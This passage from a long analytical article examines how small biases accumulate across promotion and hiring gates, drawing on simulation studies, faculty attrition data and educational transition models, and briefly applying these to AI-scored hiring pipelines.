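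In a second experiment, the size of the bias at each level depended on who held the posts above it. Du and colleagues wrote the share of variance that gender explains at level $i$ as

$$r_i^2 = w\,\frac{P_{i+1}-0.5}{P_m-0.5}\,B + (1-w)\,B$$

where $B$ is the bias that society at large would produce, $P_{i+1}$ is the share of men one level up, $P_m$ is the share of men that society expects there, and $w$ is the weight of the company's own make-up. If society expects 70% men and the level above has 60%, the company's part of the bias is half of $B$. At 50% men it disappears, but the society part remains unless $w$ is 1. This explains what happened when the researchers imposed a temporary quota of 70% women on every level above the lowest. Once the quota ended, men's advantage gradually returned in every version where society's norms had any weight.

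### How far the lesson about tiny biases holds

A popular version of this work, *This Is How Everyday Sexism Could Stop You From Getting That Promotion* (*New York Times*, 2021), shows how women's share of each level changes over ten years if evaluators undervalue women's performance by 3% or 5%. One simulated employee needs 17 performance reviews to reach the executive level, equivalent to eight and a half years in the article's simulation.

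That timescale is open to question. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) replicated the 1996 simulation in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* and found that men's cumulative advantage took decades of typical promotion cycles to appear. The simulated company starts with equal numbers of men and women at every level, so the gap can emerge only as newer people replace the original staff. If 15% leave per cycle, a fifth of the original staff remain after ten cycles and 4% after twenty. Twenty cycles take ten years if people can be promoted every six months, but fifty years if they can typically be promoted every two and a half years.

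The replication also showed that the effect required a constant difference between men's and women's average ratings, an equal spread of ratings within each group, and random departures at a low, steady rate. Meldgin and colleagues then varied the conditions and found that the bias accumulated more when fewer people left, which fits the table above, since fewer vacancies mean tougher selection. It accumulated less when departures were more closely tied to good or poor performance.

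They also found that a difference in how widely the two groups' ratings varied often had a larger cumulative effect than a difference in average ratings. The last column of the table shows how this can happen. A difference in spread has no effect at a gate that half the candidates pass, but at a very selective one it can hurt women more than a gap in averages. Meldgin and colleagues therefore suggest that developing talent and recognising high performers might bring more women to the top than programmes to reduce bias in evaluations. That advice depends on how much men's and women's ratings vary in actual companies, which a simulation can't establish.

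*Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007), which shares two authors with the 1996 paper, had already reported a similar result about the spread of scores. It simulated companies with 757, 3,578 and 27,531 managers on five, six and seven levels respectively. Giving men a bonus in their evaluations produced the strongest stratification, but a 20% larger standard deviation in men's scores had a similar effect. Smaller companies kept more women in their upper levels, partly because there were fewer competitions between the bottom level and the top.

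In simulations by Robison-Cox and colleagues, even a 5% bias left women's share of the upper levels above 17%, the figure they were trying to match. Reproducing a severe shortage took a combination of causes. With both the 5% bias and a division between core business jobs and support jobs, women made up 5% to 10% of chief executives, compared with 25% to 30% with the division alone.

A modest bias can produce a large gap, as the popular lesson holds, but only if it favours the same group every time and either the selection is severe or the process runs for a long time. A large gap at the top of a real company does not show that small biases caused it, because the simulations produce similar gaps from other inputs.

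### Who applies and who decides

The simulations described so far promote the highest-rated people whether or not they apply. *Mathematical model of gender bias and homophily in professional hierarchies* (Clifton, Hill and colleagues, 2019) separates employers' bias from candidates' decisions about whether to apply. In this model, homophily, the tendency to seek out people like oneself, makes people less likely to apply for promotion if their own gender is scarcer at the level above than at their current one.

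Their worked example begins with a level that is 40% women. If men are twice as likely as women to apply for promotion, women make up 25% of applicants and, with an unbiased employer, 25% of those promoted. The employer's stage ratio, which compares women's and men's promotion rates among applicants only, is 1.0. Among everyone eligible, women are promoted at half the rate of men, so the ratio is 0.5.

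The model expresses bias as $b$, the share of promotions that women would receive from a pool of equal numbers of men and women. If women make up a share $v$ of the current level and $u$ of the level above, and $\lambda$ is the strength of homophily, the equations simplify to

$$\frac{\text{women's promotion rate}}{\text{men's promotion rate}} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times e^{\lambda(u-v)}$$

The first factor is the employer's stage ratio and the second is the ratio of application rates. A bias of $b = 0.45$ gives a stage ratio of 0.82. If the level above has ten percentage points fewer women, homophily of $\lambda = 2$ gives an application ratio of 0.82 as well, and $\lambda = 5$ gives 0.61.

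Without bias or homophily, every level moves to half women in the long run. With bias alone, the hierarchy settles into a steady gap that is wider at each higher level. Homophily alone can have three outcomes, depending on its strength. In the example of a six-level academic hierarchy, weak homophily ($\lambda = 2$) still leads to parity, while at $\lambda = 3$ women's share of every level swings above and below half indefinitely. At $\lambda = 5$ one gender takes over almost completely, and the starting numbers determine which. So a field can stay dominated by men even when its employers are not currently biased, if too few women apply because too few are already there.

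### Bias that evaluators share

A constant difference in average ratings is plausible only if evaluators are biased in the same direction. Arbuzov (2026) models this in *Decision System Engineering* by treating each evaluator's score as the sum of the candidate's true quality, a lasting bias, and a random error that is new each time. Part of the bias may be common to all evaluators, part shared by those on the same panel, and part individual.

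Averaging over a panel removes chance errors but not shared bias. If $k$ evaluators' biases vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ and have correlation $\rho$ with one another, the variance of their average bias is

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many evaluators join. With a correlation of 0.9, a panel of twelve removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Its chance error meanwhile falls to 0.29 of one person's, so the panel looks far more consistent while remaining nearly as biased.

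Arbuzov treats the leaky pipeline as a series of cutoffs that share the same bias. In the worked case, half the applicants belong to a favoured group, the two groups are equally good, and each of six gates passes half the candidates who reach it. True quality has a standard deviation of 1, and chance error has a standard deviation of 0.6. Every evaluator adds 0.2 to the score of anyone in the favoured group. At the first gate, this bias explains about 0.7% of the variance in scores, a little less than the smaller bias in the 1996 simulation did. The ratios below follow from the group shares the paper reports.

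| Gate | Disfavoured group's stage ratio | Cumulative ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

Every gate satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the cumulative ratio of pass rates falls below four-fifths by the third gate. The favoured group grows from 50% to 61% of the remaining candidates. The stage ratio moves toward 1 although the bias stays the same, and the gap in pass rates shrinks from 6.8 percentage points at the first gate to 1.6 at the last. If all six gates had the first gate's ratio, the cumulative ratio would have fallen to 0.43, so a constant bias in scores compounds less than a constant stage ratio.

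Shared preferences can have longer-lasting effects when the people selected become the next selectors. Arbuzov simulates a team of twelve made up of two types. Each time a random member leaves, the team hires a replacement from 60 applicants by averaging its members' scores. When members have no preference for their own type, a team split 9 to 3 takes a median of 12 replacements to return to balance. The median rises to 56 if each member adds 1.0 to the scores of applicants of their own type, and to 1,331 if each adds 1.5. This resembles strong homophily, except that the majority sustains itself through its choices rather than through who applies.

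These results show that shared bias is enough to produce a leaky pipeline, but not that it does so in practice. Arbuzov uses the model to propose mechanisms for 31 known patterns in fields from auctions to peer review, but compares predicted magnitudes with measurements for only one, the disagreement between two conference committees that reviewed the same papers. No one has estimated the bias from a real panel. The model's account of the leaky pipeline also leaves out people's own decisions to leave.

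### From promotion ladders to AI hiring pipelines

A hiring pipeline with three to six gates meets some of these assumptions better than a company does. A scoring model that stays unchanged through a hiring round applies the same bias to every candidate, while managers differ in their biases and are replaced over time. If the same model, or models trained on similar data, score both the résumé and the interview, their biases may also favor the same group. Hiring can also be far more selective than promotion. When tens of thousands of people apply for one post, as in the second micro1 experiment, even a small gap in average scores can produce a very low impact ratio.

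In the simulations, the effect takes decades mostly because the staff who were there at the start have to be replaced. A hiring round has no such staff, and its cumulative ratio is final once the employer has made its last offer, so the objection about the delay does not apply to it.

The slow accumulation that Du and colleagues modelled does not apply here either, because an applicant goes through a handful of assessments instead of hundreds of projects. With a 3% discount on each of six assessments, the formula above gives a gap of only 0.07 standard deviations, or an impact ratio of about 0.94 if half the candidates pass. A serious disparity after so few assessments would require a larger bias in each one.

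Random attrition is also doubtful. The many micro1 applicants who never finished the AI interview, for instance, may have differed from those who did. Homophily could affect who applies or drops out, but applicants rarely know who else has passed each gate, so it should have less influence than in a company where everyone can see who is at the level above. The people hired don't replace the software that selected them, although a similar feedback loop could develop over several rounds if the employer retrains its model on past hires.

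The fixed series in Arbuzov's model most resembles a hiring pipeline, because a single group of candidates passes through it once. Its cumulative ratio is 0.75 after three gates and 0.64 after six. These figures assume that every gate measures the same quality with the same bias. A pipeline that checks keywords, then coding skill, then a manager's impression may satisfy neither assumption, and the bias at one gate could then exceed or offset the bias at another.

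## What career data show about where people are lost

In simulations of promotion, very different causes produce similar shortages of women at the top. Records of real careers can help narrow down the causes if they include the dates people entered and left. The most common evidence, a count of who holds which post in a single year, doesn't show when people entered or left.

### Demographic inertia

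Suppose a university has 1,000 professors, 10% of them women, and a career lasts 30 years. From now on, half of all new professors are women, and nobody leaves before retirement. If the women already there are spread evenly across the age groups, women will make up 23% of professors after 10 years, 37% after 20 and 50% only after 30. Because of this lag, called *demographic inertia*, a snapshot in year 10 would show a wide gap at a university that had hired equally for a decade.

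Shaw and Stanton (2012), in *Leaks in the pipeline*, estimated how much of the gender gap in US science and engineering the lag could explain. Their model runs from undergraduates through graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and assistant professors to tenured (permanent) professors, with the size of each stage taken from National Science Foundation records for 1979 to 2006. In the model, men and women are equally likely to drop out, and each stage fills its vacancies from the one below in proportion to the sexes there. If 30% of postdoctoral researchers are women, for example, so are 30% of new assistant professors.

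To locate the losses, Shaw and Stanton ran the model separately for each step, using women's actual share of the earlier stage over the years to predict their share of the later stage in 2006. They called the actual share divided by the predicted share the *inertial effect*. A value of 1 means the lag fully accounts for women's share, and a lower value means their share is smaller than the lag predicts.

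| Later stage | Predicted from | Predicted share of women | Actual share | Inertial effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | Undergraduates | 49% | 43% | 0.89 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | Graduate students | 42% | 33% | 0.79 |
| Assistant professors | Graduate students | 39% | 28% | 0.71 |
| Tenured professors | Assistant professors | 18% | 19% | 1.09 |

The top rank had the fewest women, but in the model, the earlier mix of men and women among assistant professors fully accounted for this. The largest unexplained loss came between graduate school and the first faculty post. With equal chances, women would have made up 39% of assistant professors. The actual share was 28%, which means women's chance of making that step was about 0.61 times men's. In mathematics and computer science, the model predicted 37% and the actual share was 17%.

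The loss between graduate school and an assistant professorship had been shrinking. In separate runs for successive periods, the inertial effect at this step rose from 0.50 in 1979–1985 to 0.83 in 2000–2006.

The model cannot show why women were missing or whether employers had turned them down. Shaw and Stanton cite a study in which women who applied for faculty posts were slightly more likely than men to get an interview and an offer. But women's share of applicants was far below their share of new PhDs, so most of that loss happened before hiring committees reviewed applications. They also cite experiments and studies of recommendation letters that found bias against women at the hiring stage.

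### Hiring compared with attrition

To separate entry from later loss, researchers need to know who joined and who left each year. *Gendered hiring and attrition on the path to parity for academic faculty* (LaBerge, Wapman and colleagues, 2024) used yearly staff lists from nearly all PhD-granting US universities. The lists cover 268,769 tenured and tenure-track professors in 111 fields from 2011 to 2020. The researchers inferred gender from first names and kept the 88% whose names clearly indicated it. They counted anyone who joined a field as a hire and anyone who left, including retirees, as attrition.

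For each field and year, they calculated how women's share would have changed from hiring alone and from departures alone. Women's share rose in 106 of the 111 fields, and the average change across all fields was an increase of 4.8 percentage points over the decade. Hiring had a bigger effect than departures in 90.1% of fields.

Attrition also raised women's share in 74% of fields, even though women were more likely to leave than men at the same career stage. A hypothetical department shows how both can be true.

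| | Men | Men who left | Women | Women who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near retirement | 200 | 30 (15%) | 25 | 4 (16%) |
| Earlier in career | 500 | 10 (2%) | 275 | 8 (2.9%) |
| Everyone | 700 | 40 (5.7%) | 300 | 12 (4.0%) |

Women leave at a higher rate than men in both age groups but at a lower rate overall, because far more of the men are about to retire. Women's share of the department rises from 30% to 30.4%. Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that the department was better at keeping women than men.

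LaBerge and colleagues therefore compared people of the same career age. They simulated the decade 500 times for each field, with men and women equally likely to leave at every career age and hiring following its real pattern. The actual faculty of 2020 had 1,378 fewer women than the simulated one, a loss equal to 0.67% of all professors, or about 72 average departments. The difference was statistically significant in only 16 fields, and in one of these, gender studies, the shortfall was in men. Small fields vary so much by chance that a real difference can be hard to detect.

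They then projected women's share of the faculty to 2060 under five sets of assumptions. The figures are averages across 11 broad areas of study.

| Hiring | Attrition | Change in women's share, 2020–2060 |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2011–2020 | As observed | +2.8 points |
| As in 2011–2020 | Equal for men and women | +4.5 points |
| Half of all hires are women | As observed | +9.9 points |
| Women's share of hires rises 0.5 points a year | As observed | +16.7 points |
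| Women's share of hires rises 0.5 points a year | Equal for men and women | +18.4 points |

The first row shows the effect of inertia alone, as recent hires gradually replace older professors. Closing the attrition gap adds 1.7 points. Changes to hiring add much more, but the changes being compared are not equal in size. The second row removes an existing gap, whereas the last two add 20 points to women's share of hires by 2060, taking several areas well past parity. The third row is the fairer comparison, but its average understates the movement towards parity because it includes areas such as health and education, where women are already the majority and their share would fall.

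"Hiring" in this study also covers more than the choices of hiring committees. A field's new professors are mostly men if few women studied the subject, finished a doctorate or applied. The result shows that most of the shortage arises before people join the faculty, but it doesn't show at which stage.

### Small yearly gaps over a long career

Another finding from the same employment records seems to point the other way. *Gender and retention patterns among U.S. faculty* (Spoon, LaBerge and colleagues, 2023) compared women's and men's chances of leaving among 245,270 professors. Women were 6% more likely than men to leave in a given year as assistant professors, 10% as associate professors and 19% as full professors, according to the summary in *Forward steps, lingering gaps* (Bombaci, Farr and colleagues, 2025). Women remained more likely to leave after the researchers adjusted for career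 age, the employer's prestige and where people had trained.

If 5% of male full professors leave each year and women leave at a rate 19% higher, the retention ratio is 0.99 after one year and 0.82 after 20. In slides that preceded publication, Spoon and colleagues estimated that a group hired with equal numbers of men and women would be 40% women by the end of their careers, which implies a retention ratio of 0.67.

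A loss of that size is compatible with the projection's 1.7 points. The 40% describes people who have faced the gap for a whole career, while the projection covers the entire faculty, most of whom have faced it for only part of one. New hires also keep refilling the lower ranks. An employer concerned about its total share of women would start with recruitment, but LaBerge and colleagues' result does not show that it treats the women it already has well.

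### Stages without a gap

Some stages show no disadvantage for women. Miller and Wai's retrospective study of Americans with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) found that women who graduated in the 1970s and 1980s were less likely than men to go on to a STEM doctorate, but that the difference disappeared in the 1990s. Shaw and Stanton's model fits this fairly well, since women's share of graduate students was close to the model's prediction and exceeded it in engineering and mathematics.

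In Northwestern University's *Think again about gender gap in science* (2015), Miller added that men and women with doctorates in physical science and engineering were equally likely to become assistant professors and to gain tenure. The exceptions were life science and economics, where more women than men were lost between the doctorate and an assistant professorship. An engineering faculty could treat its women graduates the same as men and still have very few women professors if few women chose the subject in the first place.

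In a 2023 review, Stephen Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams, who had previously disagreed about the evidence, examined six areas where women in academic science might face bias. They concluded that women on the tenure track did as well as men in grant funding, journal acceptances and recommendation letters, and had an advantage in hiring. They found bias against women in teaching ratings and in salaries, though the salary bias was smaller than people often claim. The review mainly concerns how others judge women who have applied for something or already hold a post, so its finding on hiring could be correct even if fewer women apply or more of them later resign.

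Other studies have found gaps between men and women. *Impact of gender on the formation and outcome of formal mentoring relationships* (2022) examined which graduate students and postdoctoral researchers went on to train students of their own. Women were less likely to do so, and the difference did not shrink between 2000 and 2010, although women's share of graduate students grew. In the life sciences, the difference remained after accounting for the mentors' own achievements. This does not directly contradict Miller's statement, because becoming a mentor is not the same as getting a tenure-track post.

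Spoon and colleagues argue that most of the conflicting studies are right about the people they sampled. Earlier research concentrated on assistant professors, STEM fields and prestigious universities, where the gender gap in leaving is smallest. In their own data, women assistant professors were no more likely to leave than men in any broad area of STEM. The gap was widest among full professors outside STEM at less prestigious universities.

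Small samples and differences in rank can mislead as well. *Automatically assembling a full census of an academic field* compared North American computer science faculty in 2011 and 2017. By 2017, 15.5% of the women and 14.3% of the men had left, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among both assistant and full professors, women left at a lower rate than men. Their overall rate was higher because a larger share of women were associate professors, the rank with the most departures for both sexes. The study cautions against reading much into two snapshots and recommends yearly censuses.

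### Following a cohort

The alternative to a snapshot is to follow everyone who started in a given period. In *Factors associated with academic-medicine faculty attrition before promotion to senior rank*, Pérez, Freeman and colleagues (2026) did this for doctors who had entered US medical schools between 1993 and 2001. They followed 34,478 people who took a first full-time faculty post as instructor or assistant professor from 2000 onwards. For up to 19 years, they recorded whether these people left academic medicine before becoming an associate or full professor.

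| Group | Faculty | Left before senior rank | Retained | Retention ratio | Adjusted odds ratio for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 18,932 | 38.8% | 61.2% | – | – |
| Women | 15,546 | 43.7% | 56.3% | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| White | 23,119 | 39.7% | 60.3% | – | – |
| Asian | 7,002 | 41.3% | 58.7% | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| Underrepresented groups | 4,357 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 0.87 | 1.31 |

The underrepresented groups are Black, Hispanic, American Indian, Native Alaskan, Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander doctors. The table compares women with men, and the other two groups with White faculty.

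Before adjustment, women were 12% more likely than men to leave (43.7% against 38.8%). The odds of leaving, which are the number who left divided by the number who stayed, were 0.78 for women and 0.63 for men, giving an odds ratio of 1.22. The ratio rises to 1.28 after adjusting for factors including debt, career plans, department, first rank, research grants and length of follow-up. Because this is a ratio of odds, it does not mean that women were 28% more likely to leave.

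The ratio for the underrepresented groups falls from 1.39 to 1.31 with the same adjustments, so differences in background and first posts explain some of their disadvantage, but far from all of it. These adjustments can also hide unfairness. If a hospital is more likely to offer one group the lower post of instructor, comparing people with the same first post leaves out that decision.

If staying counts as passing, every retention ratio in the table meets the four-fifths rule. However, the women's gap is about nine times its standard error, and three stages with a ratio of 0.92 each would give a combined ratio of 0.78, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

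"Retained" includes both doctors who reached senior rank and those still waiting for promotion when the study ended, so the 0.92 may not reflect slower promotion. The comparison also begins at the first faculty post, which only 31% of the graduates ever took, so it leaves out any difference between groups in the much larger loss before that point.

The size of a measured gap also depends on how long researchers follow people. Scheuermann, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Race, Gender, and Faculty Retention in Academic Medicine*, found that 75.9% of women and 77.4% of men were still in academic medicine three years after their first appointment, a ratio of 0.98. After ten years the figures were 45.1% and 48.9%, a ratio of 0.92.

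The career stage at which a study begins also affects where losses appear. Zhao, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the gender attrition gap in academic psychology*, followed 78,216 psychologists from their first publication and counted them as lost when they stopped publishing. Among those who started between 2000 and 2004, women's yearly risk of loss in the first three years was up to five percentage points higher than that of men with similar records, and the gap closed by year 15. Among US professors, by contrast, the gap is widest at the top rank. Many of the psychologists lost early never became professors, so a study that begins with professors would leave them out.

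### Rejection and resignation

When the share of women falls between two ranks, the institution may have turned women down, or women may have left before it decided. Thomas, Poole and Herbers (2015), in *Gender in Science and Engineering Faculties*, could distinguish the two because they had the staff lists of one large US research university and knew how each person's time there ended. They followed three overlapping cohorts for seven years each. The university did not deny tenure to any woman in the three cohorts. The last cohort's assistant professors fared as follows.

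| Outcome by 2012 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant professors in 2005 | 28 | 65 |
| Promoted with tenure | 17 (61%) | 51 (78%) |
| Denied tenure | 0 | 4 (6%) |
| Resigned | 10 (36%) | 9 (14%) |
| Still an assistant professor | 1 (4%) | 1 (2%) |

Among people who received a tenure decision, all 17 women and 51 of 55 men got tenure, so women's success rate at this stage was 1.08 times men's. But among everyone who was an assistant professor in 2005, women's promotion rate was 0.77 times men's, which fails the four-fifths rule.

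With so few people, this is weak evidence about universities in general. The difference in resignations is just large enough to be significant by the usual test ($z$ is about 2.4), but the difference in promotions is not (about 1.8). Resignation rates were higher for women in all three cohorts, though some people count twice because the cohorts overlap.

Thomas and colleagues also asked where these patterns would lead if they continued. Their model is

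$$\Omega(t+7) = A\,\Omega(t) + B$$

where $\Omega$ lists the number of people in each position, $A$ holds the shares who move from one position to another in seven years, and $B$ is the number of new hires. With constant $A$ and $B$, the make-up of the faculty eventually stops changing. The principle is easiest to see with a single rank. If a department hires ten men and ten women in each period, and 20% of the men and 25% of the women leave, numbers settle at 50 men and 40 women, the point at which departures equal hires. Women stay at 44% however long the department waits.

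In the full model, women never exceeded 37% of the faculty at current rates, so inertia could explain a delay in reaching parity but not the failure to reach it. Equal recruitment of assistant professors helped more than equal retention, which agrees with LaBerge and colleagues' projections. The model reached parity only when it combined equal recruitment and retention of assistant professors with the last cohort's equal rates of promotion to full professor.

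The staff lists were incomplete too, because they missed anyone who joined after one list and resigned before the next. When the researchers traced these people separately, they found that up to 15% of newly hired women assistant professors had joined and left between lists, a higher share than among men.

The opposite pattern also occurs. Box-Steffensmeier, Cunha and colleagues (2015), in *Survival Analysis of Faculty Retention and Promotion in the Social Sciences*, tracked assistant professors at 19 US universities from the year of hire. Half of the men and half of the women had left by the ninth year, with no significant difference in retention, but men were more likely to get tenure. Either pattern could appear as the same fall in women's share from assistant to associate professor. However, a university with this pattern should look at its promotion decisions, while the one that Thomas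 and colleagues studied should ask why women resign.

The two kinds of loss are sometimes hard to separate, because people who expect a refusal may resign first. The reasons people leave therefore matter as well as the rates. In the survey that accompanied the 2023 study, women were more likely than men to feel pushed out of their jobs, and men were more likely to feel drawn to better ones. CU Boulder's *Harsh workplace climate is pushing women out of academia* (2023) adds that men were about as likely as women to leave for work-life balance, a common explanation for women's departures.

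*Devaluation underlies gendered US faculty departures across disciplines and institutions* (Spoon, Mendy and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,615 written answers from the same survey. Among people who had left academia, 48% of women and 22% of men mentioned feeling devalued, which covers exclusion, disrespect and being held to different standards. People may remember a job more harshly after leaving it, so the researchers also checked which current professors left in the two years after answering. Of the 42 women who left, 45% had mentioned devaluation, compared with 14% of the men who left.

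The survey took place during the pandemic, and only 14.1% of those invited took part. The analysis cannot prove that devaluation caused anyone to leave, but many of these women described unfair evaluations as part of the problem. If a personnel file recorded their departures as voluntary, the loss would appear to be their own choice.

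## Why later gates can look fairer than they are

Pass rates at a late gate depend on who is still in the pool as well as on how candidates are judged there. At the university that Thomas and colleagues studied, women who came up for tenure were slightly more successful than men. The tenure committee may have favoured women, or the remaining women may have been stronger candidates on average than the remaining men. The second explanation is possible because a larger share of the women had already resigned, and the strongest candidates may have been the most likely to stay.

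### Selection among survivors

Suppose an employer's first gate holds one group to a higher standard. Fewer people from that group pass, but those who do are stronger on average than the others who pass. If the second gate has the same bias, their extra strength offsets part of that bias, and the gap in pass rates shrinks.

Suppose two equally good groups, A and B, go through two gates. At each gate, candidates' unbiased scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Evaluators at both gates mark every member of B down by 0.3. Candidates need a final score above 0 to pass, so a B candidate needs an unbiased score above 0.3. The first gate passes 50% of A and 38.2% of B, a stage ratio of 0.764.

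The stage ratio at the second gate is

$$s_2=\frac{P(S_2>0.3\mid S_1>0.3)}{P(S_2>0\mid S_1>0)}$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are a candidate's unbiased scores at the two gates. It depends on how closely the two scores are correlated.

| Correlation of the two scores | A's pass rate at gate two | B's pass rate at gate two | Stage ratio at gate two | Cumulative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.764 | 0.584 |
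| 0.5 | 66.7% | 58.5% | 0.877 | 0.670 |
| 1 (same score) | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.764 |

Before the markdown is applied, the B members who pass the first gate average 1.00 on its score, and the A members who pass average 0.80. If the two gates' scores have a correlation of 0.5, half of that 0.20 lead carries over to the second score and offsets a third of the second markdown. If both gates use the same score, every B member who reaches the second gate has already met the higher effective cutoff created by the markdown, so the second markdown rejects nobody.

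A bias therefore compounds less when gates share scores. The same markdown at both gates lowers the cumulative ratio to 0.584 when the scores are unrelated, but only to 0.764 when they are identical. This is also why the stage ratio in Arbuzov's six-gate model rose from 0.87 to 0.97 while the bias stayed constant. Equal stage ratios, like the four at 0.85 in the earlier example, require either unrelated scores or a bias that grows from gate to gate.

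The same overlap makes the second gate's ratio a poor guide to its bias. In the middle row, identical treatment fails the four-fifths rule at the first gate and satisfies it at the second. With the same correlation of 0.5 and biased first gate, a second gate with no bias would have a ratio of 1.06, and one that marked B down by about 0.1 would have a ratio of exactly 1.0. If the scores are identical, every markdown from 0 to 0.3 produces a ratio of 1.0. An auditor who has only the second gate's records can't tell these cases apart.

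Selection can also make a fair gate look biased. If the first gate raises group B's scores by 0.3 and the correlation is 0.5, an unbiased second gate has a ratio of 0.94. This complicates matters for employers who balance their shortlists by group.

Selection could also explain why women in Widnall's hypothetical cohort completed science degrees at a higher rate than men. A much smaller share of the women had chosen science, and if those women were unusually committed or well prepared, they could have done better than the men even if their colleges treated them worse.

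### The debate over schooling

Sociologists ran into this problem when studying family background and education. Before 1980 they mostly used linear models of how many years of schooling people completed or whether they continued. Robert Mare's *Social Background and School Continuation Decisions* (1980) instead treated schooling as a series of transitions and analysed each one only among people who had completed the previous one. Mare used data from a 1973 survey of American men and logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of continuing.

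The results appear in Hauser and Andrew's *Another Look at the Stratification of Educational Transitions* (2006), which repeated the analysis. The table shows Mare's coefficients as percentage changes in the odds.

| Transition | Change in odds per extra year of father's schooling | Change in odds per extra year of mother's schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing elementary school | +12.6% | +18.3% |
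| Starting high school | +9.8% | +13.2% |
| Finishing high school | +8.2% | +8.5% |
| Starting college | +4.3% | +9.9% |
| Finishing college | +0.7% | +3.7% |
| Starting postgraduate study | −0.5% | +3.9% |

The effect of family income declined in a similar way, but the effects of growing up on a farm, in a broken home or in the South did not. In *Effectively Maintained Inequality*, Lucas (2001) described the decline as a nearly universal pattern in this line of research. An encouraging interpretation is that parents matter less as students grow older and that colleges treat students more equally than schools do.

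Cameron and Heckman (1998), in *Life Cycle Schooling and Dynamic Selection Bias*, challenged that interpretation. They argued that Mare's model implicitly treats students as short-sighted, and that its usual interpretation depends on arbitrary assumptions about the distribution of unobserved traits. Selection on those traits could by itself produce the decline. Few children of poorly educated parents reached college in Mare's data, and those who did probably had unusual ability or motivation. Comparing them with more ordinary children of well-educated parents makes background appear less important than it is. Cameron and Heckman's alternative model of students' choices accounted for the same data with fewer parameters.

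Studying only survivors also leaves out the disparity from earlier gates. *The Dynamics of Educational Attainment for Blacks, Hispanics, and Whites* (Cameron and Heckman, 1999) reports that White men were about 12 to 14 percentage points more likely than Black or Hispanic men to have entered college by age 24. Among high-school graduates, the gap was seven points for Black men and three for Hispanic men. A college that looked only at high-school graduates would miss much of the difference, even if selection had no effect on who the graduates were.

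### What the corrections assume

Holm and Jæger (2008), in *Selection Bias in Educational Transition Models*, set out the problem for two transitions. A student's propensities to make them are

$$y_1^*=\beta_1x+e_1,\qquad y_2^*=\beta_2x+e_2$$

where $x$ is family background, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are everything the researcher does not observe, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The student makes a transition if the propensity is above zero, but has a chance at the second only after making the first. The two-gate example has the same form if $x$ is 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A, and both effects are −0.3.

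A researcher who analyses only the students who made the first transition then estimates roughly

$$\frac{\beta_2x+\rho\lambda}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2\lambda(\lambda+\beta_1x)}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the survivors' average on the unobserved part of the first propensity. In the example, this average is 0.80 for A and 1.00 for B. The selection term $\rho\lambda$ hides part of B's disadvantage. At a correlation of 0.5, it shrinks the apparent effect of belonging to B from −0.30 to −0.20.

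The denominator represents a smaller bias in the opposite direction, which Holm and Jæger call *scaling*. Survivors are more alike than the original candidates, so the same disadvantage is larger relative to the remaining differences between them. In the example, scaling increases the size of the apparent effect to about −0.22. Researchers working with real data usually cannot separate the two biases.

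To avoid assumptions about the people who never reached the second transition, Holm and Jæger then calculated the two extreme cases, in which either none or all of those people would have made it. The interval between the extremes is as wide as the share who failed the first transition. In their samples that was about 15 percentage points in the United States, where 85% finished upper secondary school, but 74 points in Denmark, where 26% did. In three of the four countries they studied, a declining effect of family background and a constant one fit the data equally well.

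The same calculation shows how little an auditor can learn from the second gate in the example. At a correlation of 0.5, 22% of B pass both gates and 62% never reach the second, so the share of all B members that the second gate would pass lies between 22% and 84%. For A the range is 33% to 83%. The true figures are 38% for B and 50% for A, but the ranges overlap so much that the second gate could favour either group. Shadow scoring would settle the question by obtaining second-gate scores for the candidates rejected at the first gate.

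To get a definite answer, Holm and Jæger assumed that the unobserved traits at the two transitions jointly follow a normal distribution. They could not reliably estimate the correlation between these traits from each country's data alone, so they pooled 9,552 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Denmark. They used each country's pass rates as *instruments*, variables that affect one transition directly but not the other. The effects of family background were largely constant. Family income had no significant effect on completing higher education in an ordinary model that controlled for cognitive ability, but it had a strong effect in the model that allowed for selection.

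The estimated correlation was 0.81 without a measure of cognitive ability and 0.51 with one. Both figures imply substantial selection, but they depend on assumptions that are hard to defend, and Holm and Jæger say their approach is no "magic bullet". Nobody can test the assumed joint normal distribution, because half of what it describes is about people who never faced the second transition. With only three countries, there are also only three values for each pass rate, so many other differences between the school systems could affect the result.

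*Waning Coefficients?*, a later reanalysis of Mare's original survey, corrected for both selection and scaling in two steps, and the decline disappeared for father's social status and mother's schooling. Hauser and Andrew had meanwhile partly defended the pattern. They found that the effects of parents' schooling, income, father's occupation and family size fell in roughly the same proportion from one transition to the next, while those of farm origin, a broken home and a Southern birth did not. If changes in unexplained variation had caused the decline, all the effects should have shrunk in the same proportion, so the finding counts against that explanation but doesn't rule out selection.

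Xie (2011), in *Values and limitations of statistical models*, argues that every statistical solution needs additional data or assumptions. Researchers can build unobserved differences into the model and examine the consequences, or keep the conventional model and treat its results as descriptions. Read as a description, Mare's figures show that, among men who had started college, those with better-educated fathers were hardly more likely to finish. This is accurate and useful for finding the transition at which the groups diverge, but it does not show that father's education would make no difference to two equally able students.

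An auditor can likewise use stage ratios to describe outcomes or to support claims about treatment. As descriptions, the ratios need no correction. But an auditor who takes a late gate's ratio of 1.0 as evidence that the gate is unbiased is making a claim about treatment, and needs either one of these assumptions or information about the people rejected earlier.

### Working backwards from strong survivors

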